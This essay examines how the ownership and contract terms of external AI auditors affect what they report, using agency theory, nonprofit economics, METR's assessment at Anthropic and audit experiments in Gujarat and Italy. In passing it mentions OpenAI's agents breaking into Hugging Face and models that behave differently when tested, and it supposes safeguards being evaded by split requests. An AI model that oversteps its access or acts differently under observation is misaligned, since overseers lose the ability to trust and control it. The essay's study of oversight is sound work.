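# Ownership of external AI auditors: do non-profit, public and for-profit auditors serve their clients differently?

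## What are agency costs, and who is the client of an AI auditor?

An external AI auditor is an organisation outside an AI developer that assesses the developer's models or safety practices and reports a judgement on them. Most developers are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that build general-purpose AI models. An auditor whose main work is testing models is usually called an evaluator. It may try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, look for gaps in the developer's own risk assessment, or interview staff about how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the mature form of this work in *Frontier AI Auditing* as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation against standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They judged that the practice did not yet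 exist in that full sense at the end of 2025.

Developers test their own models too, and they see more than any outsider. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), accepts that internal tests were more mature than independent ones, but notes that a company evaluating itself may be more forgiving than an outsider. Developers can't simply publish everything and let people judge, because some of the material would help attackers or rivals, and most readers could not interpret it. So someone has to examine the material on other people's behalf.

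In a recent example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined internal company data and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, this was based on benchmark scores, which were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for such work, though developers give it access and tokens (the units in which they meter the use of their models).

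METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. It conceded that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

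### Agency costs

Economists have a general account of what it costs to depend on someone else in this way. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform some service on the principal's behalf, and hands over some decision-making authority in doing so. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would want. The principal can watch the agent, the agent can offer guarantees, and some gap will usually remain. The total is the agency cost of the relationship:

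agency costs = monitoring spending by the principal + bonding spending by the agent + residual loss

Jensen and Meckling mostly had company managers and shareholders in mind, but their definition also fits an auditor. Suppose a ministry hires an evaluator to test a model that it wants to buy. The ministry monitors the evaluator by paying a second team to repeat a tenth of the tests (a back-check). The time its lawyers spend on the contract is also monitoring, because Jensen and Meckling count pay schemes, budget limits and operating rules as monitoring. The evaluator buys liability insurance and forbids its staff to own shares in the developer, which is bonding, because the agent spends its own resources to make its good conduct believable. The residual loss is the harm that remains despite monitoring and bonding. For example, the evaluator might skip a tedious test that would have exposed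 a fault, and the ministry might then buy a worse model than it would have with a perfectly faithful evaluator.

Suppose the back-check costs €40,000, the evaluator's guarantees cost €10,000, and the ministry expects to lose €50,000 from what slips through. Agency costs are then €100,000. Doubling the back-check to €80,000 might cut the expected loss to €30,000, but total agency costs would rise to €120,000, so the arrangement would be worse even though the evaluator would be more faithful. Jensen and Meckling assume diminishing returns of this kind, and in their model the best level of monitoring is the one where the last dollar spent on it just pays for itself.

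Agency costs above zero therefore do not show that an arrangement is bad. Jensen and Meckling borrow the word "Nirvana" from the economist Harold Demsetz for the mistake of comparing a real arrangement with an imaginary one that has no agency costs. A charity that audits AI models imperfectly should be compared with the company or government body that would otherwise do the job, which would have imperfections of its own.

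The size of agency costs depends partly on how hard it is to measure the agent's performance and to replace the agent. Both seem hard in AI auditing. The work is specialised, a client can rarely tell a thorough test from a shallow one, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that at most a few hundred people do it full-time. Competition between auditors may not reduce these costs much. Jensen and Meckling point out that a firm with high agency costs survives if its rivals' costs are just as high.

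Agency theory also treats auditors as a remedy for agency costs. Jensen and Meckling list auditing among the tools with which shareholders restrain managers, and one of their examples of bonding is a manager's promise to have a public accountant check the books. In their model, it does not matter who pays for the checking. Investors foresee the losses that an unwatched manager will cause and offer less for the shares, so the original owner bears the cost either way and has a reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. This is a respectable argument for letting companies pay their own auditors, but it assumes that buyers compete with one another and estimate the losses without bias. People who would be hurt by an AI-assisted cyberattack have bought nothing from the developer and cannot offer a lower price, so the developer may never bear their losses.

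### Three candidates for the client

In Jensen and Meckling's definition, the agent serves the party that engages it. An AI auditor often serves a different party from the one that engages it, and three parties have a fair claim to be the client.

The developer has the most obvious claim to be the client. It signs the agreement, opens its systems and in some cases pays. Brundage and colleagues describe a field funded by a mixture of philanthropy and developers' money. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, reserves the term "third-party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to the organisation they assess. By that definition, an evaluator that signs an agreement to see a developer's internal data is a second-party auditor, or contractor. The survey gives the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that had an outside firm audit its product.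 Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

A government may instead be the client, either by commissioning an evaluator or by running its own testing body, as Britain and the United States do. It then chooses the questions and pays for the evaluation, but it may still need the developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model.

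Relying parties, such as customers, investors, insurers, regulators and the general public, act on the auditor's report without having hired the auditor. Their claim to be the client is stronger than it may seem, because developers themselves say the work is for them. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outsiders deep access and has them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. On this account the public is the client, even though Anthropic decides who gets access.

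Usually nobody needs to choose between the three, but the choice becomes unavoidable when the auditor finds a fault that the developer wants to keep quiet. For example, an evaluator might test a new model three weeks before release and discover that its safeguards against helping with hacking fail when a user splits a request into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Fixing this would delay the release by two months. The developer asks the evaluator to brief its engineers but leave the fault out of the published report.

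If the developer is the client, an evaluator that agrees has done its job. The engineers know about the fault, nobody else does, and publishing it would be the breach of duty. (Even here "the developer" covers several people. Managers with a deadline may want silence, while directors and shareholders, who would pay for a later scandal, might much rather hear about it. Jensen and Meckling warn against treating an organisation as a person with intentions of its own, and this is a good example of why.)

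A government that commissioned the test might not mind if the evaluator doesn't publish the finding, and may even prefer that nobody describes the trick before the repair is ready. But the government needs the finding in time to postpone its purchase or demand a fix, so an evaluator that leaves the finding out of its report to the government has failed.

For the relying parties, the omission is worse than having no audit, because a hospital that buys the model or an insurer that covers it will take a clean report as a reason to go ahead. They need to know that the safeguards do not work, but they do not need the recipe.

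By staying silent, the auditor serves the developer faultlessly but completely fails the other two, whom its report was supposed to protect. An auditor's agency costs therefore can't be assessed until the client is named. Whoever the client is, an outside observer can compare the auditor's report with the evidence the auditor had.

Real agreements try to separate the conclusion from the details. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which the evaluator Apollo Research works at OpenAI, which allow requests for redaction but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic gave different reasons for redaction in November. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said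 that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right about the roadmap, the public also benefits from the redactions. However, a company with a commercial interest in secrecy decided what to redact, and readers cannot check those decisions.

### How an auditor can depart from its client's goals

The simplest way for an auditor to fail its client is to put in little effort, only running the standard tests and filling in the form. Brundage and colleagues fear this kind of "checkbox exercise". Low effort is hard to catch, because the report looks clean whether the model has no faults or the auditor never looked for the ones it has.

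A lenient auditor finds the faults but reports fewer of them, or milder ones, than the evidence shows. Fees are the familiar motive, but an unpaid evaluator has one too. Brundage and colleagues observe that access to future models depends on good relations with developers, which may push assessors to soften critical conclusions. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several developers, METR acknowledged that companies could leave the process silently, that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and that it had held back some unflattering claims to protect working relationships. It also said that it stood by its conclusions. Evaluators that depend on access can still criticize developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the dangers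 of automated research. Anthropic had supplied a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for that exercise, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

An auditor may also have an agenda of its own, such as growth, publicity or a cause. People worry less about this than about leniency, but an evaluator whose donors fear AI could dwell on frightening results. Exaggerated alarm also harms clients, such as a ministry that turns down a useful product or an insurer that refuses to cover a safe one. Redaction makes exaggeration as hard to rule out as leniency. It is also not always clear which direction counts as exaggeration. When METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The same finding could worry people who fear losing control of AI and please prospective investors.

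Self-preservation overlaps with leniency, as METR's footnote suggests, but it can also make an auditor too cautious. An auditor that fears a lawsuit may hedge its findings or narrow the question until no answer could embarrass it. One contributor to the NTIA review argued that, if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry. That would protect the auditor, but a client who wanted a considered judgement on an unfamiliar risk would get less than it asked for.

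### Owners and contracts

Two sets of mechanisms might keep an auditor acting in its client's interests. One is its ownership form, which determines who controls the auditor and who may keep its surplus. There are three main forms, and for-profit ownership has two variants that matter for auditing.

| Form | Who controls the auditor | Who may keep a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | A board, often of trustees | Nobody in control; the law forbids paying it out to them (the non-distribution constraint) |
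| Public body | Ministers or officials, under statute | The state |
| For-profit company | Shareholders, through directors | Shareholders |
| Partnership (for-profit) | Partners, who usually work in the firm | Partners |
| Public benefit corporation, or PBC (for-profit) | Shareholders, through directors who must also weigh a stated public purpose | Shareholders |

Jensen and Meckling say ordinary companies differ from other organisations in that people hold claims on whatever is left after costs and can generally sell those claims without anyone's permission. An outsider can therefore buy an auditor organised as an ordinary company. Jensen and Meckling argue that the agency problem arises in all organisations, including universities, co-operatives and government bureaus. Fama and Jensen (1983) add that partnerships, financial mutuals and non-profits control it in a similar way, by separating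 the people who approve and monitor decisions from those who propose and carry them out.

The other set consists of the contract terms:

- who selects the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own has caused recurring problems in other industries;
- who pays. With pooled funding the money comes from a common fund, so that no auditee pays its own auditor;
- how the parties set the fee, and above all whether it depends on the result;
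- access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case that tests on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, since the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to that of its employees. It was itself moving into that role at the time;
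- publication rights, including who may redact and on what grounds;
- tenure, meaning how long the appointment lasts and who can end it;
- liability for a wrong or careless report;
- re-checking, for instance by back-checks.

Ownership and contract terms overlap. Jensen and Meckling regard any organisation, including charities and government bodies, as a set of contracts among individuals, and on that view ownership is itself a set of contract terms. A workable distinction is that ownership covers the arrangements among the people behind the auditor (founders, donors, shareholders, staff), while contract terms cover its dealings with the auditee, the client and the law.

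METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic offers some evidence that an auditor's contract affects its report more than its ownership does. METR is a donor-funded charity that accepts no fee, which makes it about as independent of its client as ownership allows, yet a publication clause still kept most of the key evidence from the public. But no investor-owned evaluator did the same job on the same terms, so we can't tell whether one would have said less about the redactions or reached milder conclusions. Separating the two effects requires comparing auditors with different owners under the same contract, or the same auditors under different contracts. AI has hardly any such comparisons yet, but older trades that inspect cars, factories and company accounts have quite a few.

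## Why would ownership change what an auditor reports?

Ownership matters because a contract can't cover everything an auditor might do, and whoever controls the organisation decides what happens in the gaps. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, point out that a government able to specify every detail of a service would get the same result from its own staff as from a private supplier, since it could reward and punish both for the same things. Audit contracts leave many gaps. A ministry can require twenty tests and a report by a set date, but it can't easily require the tester to be curious about an odd result, or to write "serious" where "moderate" would cause less trouble.

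### Giving up the profit

Many buyers cannot judge what they have paid for. Someone who pays for food aid in a distant country, for example, never sees whether the food arrives. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that a for-profit seller then has a reason to deliver less than it promised and keep the difference, a problem he called contract failure. The non-distribution constraint bars the people who control a non-profit from keeping the difference, so they have less reason to cheat. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent law review article, still calls this the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist. The theory applies easily to a client that can't tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, provided that the law effectively enforces the constraint and that the people in control prefer money to whatever else the organisation can give them.

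Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the argument into a model, with one change. Their buyers may know perfectly well that the work is poor, but they cannot prove it to a court. A founder first chooses between a company and a non-profit, then sells the work at an agreed price, and only afterwards decides how good to make it. Work of quality q costs c(q) to produce, and each unit of quality that the founder withholds costs b in lost reputation or a bad conscience. In a company, the founder keeps every dollar saved on quality. In a non-profit, the founder can spend that dollar only on perks, such as nicer offices or longer holidays, which are worth less than cash. Call their value d to the dollar, with d below 1. The founder stops improving the work at the point where

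company: c′(q) = b

non-profit: d · c′(q) = b

Here c′(q) is the cost of one more unit of quality. Since that cost rises with quality, the non-profit always does better work. As an invented example, suppose that c(q) is q²/2, so that the tenth unit of quality costs about 10 and the twentieth about 20. With b = 10 and d = 0.5, the same selfish founder would stop at a quality of 10 in a company and 20 in a non-profit.

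A selfish founder might still choose the non-profit form, because buyers can see it, expect better work from a non-profit and pay more for it. In the example, suppose buyers will pay 1,000 for quality of 20 and a fixed sum less for each unit below that. The founder does better as a non-profit if that sum is more than 45, and as a company if it is less. Glaeser and Shleifer reach a similar general result, that non-profits take over markets where buyers care a lot about the quality that no contract can guarantee, and companies take over the rest.

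The buyer of an audit may not want quality. A developer that wants only a certificate for its website will pay nothing extra for a tough auditor, and may pay extra for a soft one. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument requires that cheating harms the buyer, makes money for the cheat, and has some non-financial drawback for the cheat. A skimped audit commissioned by a ministry meets all three conditions. A lenient audit commissioned by the developer does not meet the first, because it does not harm the buyer, unless the developer's own customers distrust certificates from for-profit auditors and so give it a reason to hire a non-profit.

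In a footnote, Glaeser and Shleifer respond to the economist Sherwin Rosen, who had asked why diamond sellers are not non-profits. They say buyers have other protection, since the Gemological Institute of America often certifies the stones. The institute is itself a non-profit, "presumably" in part to assure buyers that sellers would find it hard to corrupt. This is a guess about motives, but it extends the theory from skimping on the work to leniency.

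In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a for-profit owner who receives an unrestricted gift keeps it and produces the same quality as before. In a non-profit, the gift pays for perks for the managers. If each further perk pleases them less than the last, they are less tempted to save another dollar on quality, so quality rises. By this logic, a well-endowed evaluator should be harder to tempt than one that has to earn next month's salaries. But Glaeser and Shleifer also predict that donors will give less as other income comes in, dollar for dollar in their model. A charity that starts charging fees could therefore lose the donations that had made it hard to tempt.

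### Cutting costs where the contract is silent

Hart and colleagues compare a private contractor with a public employee, in a model they apply mainly to prisons. Each can put effort into finding cheaper ways to do the job, which usually lower its quality, and into finding better ways to do it. The contract covers neither kind of effort. They differ in who has the right to approve a change. The private contractor can adopt a cheaper method without asking anyone, but has to negotiate with the government to get paid for a better one. The public employee needs the government's permission for both.

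Let s(e) be the money saved by putting effort e into cutting costs, and h(e) the harm that the cheaper method does to quality. One more unit of effort costs 1. The right amount of cost-cutting and the amounts that each party actually chooses are then

best for society: s′(e) − h′(e) = 1

private contractor: s′(e) = 1

public employee: (λ/2) · (s′(e) − h′(e)) = 1

The contractor ignores the harm and so cuts too much. The public employee takes the harm into account, because the government will not approve a change without weighing it, but gets at most half of the gain. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the employee is to replace. If the government can take the idea and give the job to someone else, λ is low and the employee has little reason to look for ideas. For improvements, the contractor receives half the value of a better method and the employee receives λ/2 of it.

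An evaluator might cut costs by replacing the people who try to break a model's safeguards with a script that repeats last year's attacks. The script satisfies a contract that requires "adversarial testing" but misses new attacks. The evaluator might improve quality by developing a test that shows whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Hart and colleagues' model leaves out charities, but Glaeser and Shleifer's d can be added to it fairly easily. A charity controls its own methods, as a company does, but values each dollar it gains at only d dollars. The table compares the three forms of ownership using made-up numbers. Effort e spent on cutting costs saves 20√e and does harm of 1 per unit, effort i spent on better tests produces value of 20√i, and the charity's d is 0.5.

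| Who does the work | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on better tests | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 25 | 100 | 150 |
| Company | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Charity (d = 0.5) | 25 | 6 | 94 |
| Public body, staff hard to replace (λ = 1) | 11 | 25 | 119 |
| Public body, staff easy to replace (λ = 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 36 |

The ranking depends on the numbers, but the pattern is general. The company cuts costs until the harm cancels the whole gain, and it makes up some of the loss with better tests. The charity cuts fewer corners but also innovates less. The public body can come first or last depending on how it treats its staff. Hart and colleagues conclude that public provision is better where shortcuts do a lot of damage, as long as either innovation matters little or public employees have good reasons to innovate. In AI evaluation, shortcuts clearly do a lot of damage, and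 innovation matters because an evaluator that never invented new tests would soon be useless. The case for a public evaluator therefore depends on whether government can reward clever testers and keep them.

Hart and colleagues say that private suppliers would face exactly the right incentives if consumers bought the service directly, could assess its quality and had plenty of suppliers to choose from. But people who rely on an audit usually can't assess its quality, which is why they wanted an auditor. Competition alone is therefore unlikely to give auditors the right incentives.

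### Staff who care about the work

So far everyone has wanted money or comfort. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, look at workers who also want the job to succeed. The chance that a project succeeds equals the worker's effort e, which the employer can't observe. The worker chooses

e = B + θ

where B is a bonus for success and θ is what success is worth to the worker for its own sake. The best bonus for an employer who values success at π is B = (π − θ)/2, or nothing if the worker cares at least as much as the employer does. (This holds when the worker has no attractive alternative.) Suppose that π = 0.6. A worker with θ = 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.25 and succeeds 35% of the time. One with θ = 0.3 gets only 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time, so the employer pays less and gets more.

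Testers' own motivation matters in auditing because a bonus for success is hard to design. Testers paid for each fault would report many trivial ones, and testers paid for satisfied clients would report none. If testers badly want to find out whether a model is dangerous, their employer does not need to design such a bonus.

Besley and Ghatak deliberately set aside public or private ownership, since any organisation can have a mission. One of their examples, the cosmetics chain The Body Shop, was a for-profit company. Ownership still matters because staff may fear that someone will change the mission after they have joined. Besley and Ghatak call this "mission drift" and see it as a reason to have a board of trustees. A tester who took a pay cut to look for dangerous behaviour in models will probably work less hard if new owners turn the firm into a marketing service for developers, and might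 not have joined if that had seemed likely. On this view, non-profit status helps assure employees, as well as clients, that the mission will last.

The promise can fail, because donors have missions of their own. Besley and Ghatak expect that a donor or government that makes its money conditional on a change of mission will demotivate the people doing the work. In their model, a mission-driven employer also has to raise its bonuses to keep workers once they can earn enough in the profit-seeking sector, although their motivation, θ, still lets it pay less than the market rate. Evaluators recruit from much the same small pool of people as developers, so they can expect this pressure to raise pay.

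### Partners, users and insurers as owners

Workers or customers can own a firm, as alternatives to investor, non-profit or government ownership. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) notes that a firm typically belongs to one class of the people who deal with it, which may be those who supply its capital, work there or buy its product.

Hansmann's *The Ownership of Enterprise* explains who owns a firm by comparing the costs of contracting with it and the costs of owning it. People who deal with a firm by contract may suffer from its market power, from being locked in, or from knowing less than it does, and the book lists at least six such sources of cost. Making those people the owners removes the firm's reason to exploit them, but owners have to bear risk, supervise managers and agree with one another. The arrangement with the lowest total cost tends to prevail, so ownership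 should go to a group that would suffer badly as outsiders and can run a firm without much trouble.

Partners in an audit firm can judge one another's work far better than a distant shareholder could, and they probably agree on most things, so they can govern the firm with little difficulty. But their income comes from fees, and the people who rely on their audits remain outsiders whom partner ownership does nothing to protect.

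Users could own an auditor together. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that early savings and loan associations in the United States belonged to their customers, partly because customers feared for their savings. A group of hospitals could likewise own an evaluator that tests medical AI. The hospitals would want to hear about faults because they would be using the product. But a hundred hospitals with different budgets and patients might find it hard to agree on what to test.

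Insurers look even better in theory. An insurer that covers the damage a model may do loses money when an auditor wrongly clears the model, and a handful of insurers could agree on a programme of tests fairly easily. But their interests don't exactly match the public's. Insurers care about the harms they cover, which may not include the worst ones, and they could use an alarming report to justify a higher premium.

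### A simple condition for reporting a fault

The theories fit together better if we look at one decision. The following model is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. An auditor has found a fault that the developer would like it to leave out. It reports the fault if

m + pL ≥ dR

The left side is what the auditor gains by reporting. It fulfils its mission, which it values at m, and avoids the chance p that someone catches the concealment and makes it pay a penalty L. The right side is the future business or access R that the developer would take away, weighted by d, which is how much that loss matters to the people in control. d has the same role in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, where an owner feels the whole loss and a manager who could not have kept the profit feels less of it.

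Let p = 0.1, L = 200 and R = 100. A company with d = 1 and m = 10 has 30 on the left and 100 on the right, so it conceals the fault. A charity with d = 0.5 and m = 40 has 60 on the left and 50 on the right, so it reports the fault. Suppose instead that the charity tests only unreleased models and cannot work without access from the developer. Losing access would end both its income and its mission, so d rises to 1. The right side is then 100, and the charity also conceals the fault. The table shows what happens to all three auditors when the contract improves in one respect.

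| Auditor | Original terms | R cut to 20 | p raised to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (d = 1, m = 10) | 30 against 100: conceals | 30 against 20: reports | 110 against 100: reports |
| Charity with other work (d = 0.5, m = 40) | 60 against 50: reports | 60 against 10: reports | 140 against 50: reports |
| Charity that needs access (d = 1, m = 40) | 60 against 100: conceals | 60 against 20: reports | 140 against 100: reports |

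Ownership affects what an auditor reports through d and m, and the contract affects it through R, p and L. A long fixed appointment or a fee from a common fund lowers R, a back-check raises p, and legal liability raises L. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed terms of this kind for environmental auditors without changing who owned the audit firms.

Either set of terms can make up for weakness in the other. With p and L at their original values, the company reports as long as R is no more than 30, the dependent charity up to 60 and the independent charity up to 120. Choosing an independent charity over a company therefore changes what is reported only when R is above 30 but no more than 120. Both report when R is 20, for example, and both conceal when it is 150. Similarly, if the chance of detection is at least 45%, the company will report the fault even when R is 100, so its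 ownership is not a concern.

The auditor's size also affects R. A company that audits forty firms risks little by offending one of them, while a charity that works with three developers loses a third of its access if one leaves. A large enough company could therefore be more willing than the charity to report findings a client dislikes, despite having shareholders. Few developers build the most capable models, so size gives less protection in frontier AI than it would in vehicle inspection, for example.

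### Doubts about the theories

The theory is weakest for charities that earn their income from the people they judge. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a law review article that criticises Hansmann, accepts a version of contract failure for donors, who never see the result of their giving, but denies that it explains non-profits that serve paying customers. If this is right, a charity that lives on grants and a charity that invoices developers have little in common except their legal form. The second might well have a d close to 1, since its managers' salaries depend on its clients.

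Non-profit managers may also enjoy perks almost as much as profit. People who run research organisations care a lot about having a bigger team and a seat at important meetings. A developer can offer both, and a non-profit has no shareholders to object. Glaeser, in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, notes that non-profit boards rarely answer to anyone outside, and argues that many non-profits come to resemble workers' cooperatives, with the need to compete in outside markets as the main check. *Agents Without Principals* adds that the resulting waste could cost clients more than the profit they were trying to avoid. It also points out that the non-distribution constraint can't help anyone choose between two non-profits. As a remedy, Glaeser and Shleifer propose a board made up of donors or other people who cannot enjoy the perks.

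Even if non-profit status works, concern for reputation may work as well without restricting profits. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extends Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeated dealings and finds that founders prefer for-profit status when they can sustain a reputation. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) cites for-profit lenders such as BancoSol and Compartamos, which have widened access to capital in developing countries. The argument is fair for lending, where borrowers soon learn how a lender treats them. But an auditor's reputation depends on someone discovering a fault that it left out of its report, which may take years or never happen. When it does happen, the developer has usually fixed the fault quietly and has no reason to tell anyone who missed it.

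In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, non-profit status protects clients only if the founder cannot convert the non-profit into a company after collecting the money. They considered American law fairly reliable in preventing this, despite some abuses, but a client who chooses a charity for its independence still has reason to check whether it could convert.

Public bodies don't need fees, but they answer to ministers. A minister who has promised to attract AI companies, or has already announced that the health service will use a certain model, can cut a testing body's budget or replace its head. This threat counts as a large R in the reporting condition. Hart and colleagues consider two ways in which politicians can distort the choice of owner. A corrupt politician contracts out too much, because a private firm will pay a bribe for a secure contract, whereas a public manager who can be replaced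 has no secure position to pay for. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs keeps too much in-house. Besley and Ghatak add that a change of government can suddenly demotivate a public agency if the new ministers impose a mission that its staff do not share.

A strong mission also creates a danger that the reporting condition hides, because the auditor in it has really found a fault. Suppose that it has found nothing, and that its staff or donors would value a frightening report at g even if it were exaggerated. It raises a false alarm if

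g > pL + dR

assuming the same penalty and the same chance of detection as for concealment. Give the independent charity g = 40. Under the original terms it stays honest, because 40 is less than 20 + 50. After R falls to 20, it raises the alarm, because 40 is more than 20 + 10. The change that made every auditor report real faults has also removed the charity's main reason not to invent one. Raising p to 0.5 has no such side effect, because a back-check exposes exaggeration as readily as concealment. The company, with g = 10, stays honest throughout. Anyone who wants to shield a mission-driven auditor from developers' displeasure should therefore pay for re-checking as well.

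The theories are also hard to test. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that if a court cannot verify the quality of a service, an economist probably can't measure it either. Companies and non-profits may look identical in the data and still differ in ways it doesn't capture. They think this may be why some studies of hospitals found no difference between owners. Auditing is easier to study in one respect, because the thing audited still exists. A researcher can send a second inspector to the same factory or put the same car through the test again, and compare the two reports.

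## How far can contract terms change what an auditor reports?

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed the terms on which private audit firms worked at about half of 473 industrial plants and kept the old terms at the rest. They then checked the audit reports from both groups against fresh measurements at the same plants.

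### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's smoke and waste water, and send the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

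A plant could choose a firm that would give it a clean report. Plants under the old system said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, some firms can't have been taking all the samples. A firm that had agreed the result in advance had no reason to pay a laboratory, so lenient auditors also did less work.

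The new terms differed in four ways:

- the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit;
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

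Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old terms, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, and put 73% of them in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old terms falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new terms. Some false reporting continued under the new terms. Auditors placed 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

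Nine firms worked under both sets of terms at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new terms, so more honest firms signing up for the new system can't explain the result. When they also compared these firms' reports with the back-checks, the estimate pointed the same way, but the sample was too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

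This experiment is a very direct test of contract terms, because the same firm, with the same owners, reported differently depending on who chose it, who paid it and who might check its work. But every auditor in the sample was a private firm. Engineering colleges and similar institutions audit the most polluting plants in Gujarat, and the experiment did not include those audits, so we can't tell from it whether a college would have reported more accurately than a company under the old terms.

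Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new terms were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old terms, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old terms account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator behaved, since honest audits would change what a plant did only if someone was going to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

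### Which term did the work?

All the changes except the accuracy bonus were introduced together, so the experiment compares the whole package with the old system. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If nobody checked its readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work. Back-checks would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Assigning auditors by lottery would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the samples. In the reporting condition, m + pL ≥ dR, the lottery and the pool cut R (the business a truthful auditor could lose), the back-checks raised p (the chance of getting caught), and the better-paid work may have raised L (what a caught auditor stood to lose). Any one of these changes might have been enough,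 or an auditor might have needed all three.

Reported pollution under the new terms drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also worked on their own. At plants under the old terms, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised that it could happen there too. Higher income alone does not seem to have made firms honest, since a firm that worked in both groups had the extra money whichever group it was auditing.

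An Italian reform gives better evidence on the effect of who chooses the auditor. Professional accountants audit the budget of every Italian municipality, and until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council chose them for a three-year term, renewable once. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a random draw from a public list. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses data on 5,603 municipalities to compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one. The auditors were self-employed accountants both before and after the reform, their duties did not change, and national rules kept their fees within a narrow range.

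The draw broke up some close ties between auditors and towns. Before it, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and afterwards fewer than 1% did. The share reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns with a drawn auditor improved their budget surplus by 8% and repaid 9% more debt, mainly by collecting over 20% more property tax. Vannutelli finds that the extra tax came from taxing more property rather than raising rates.

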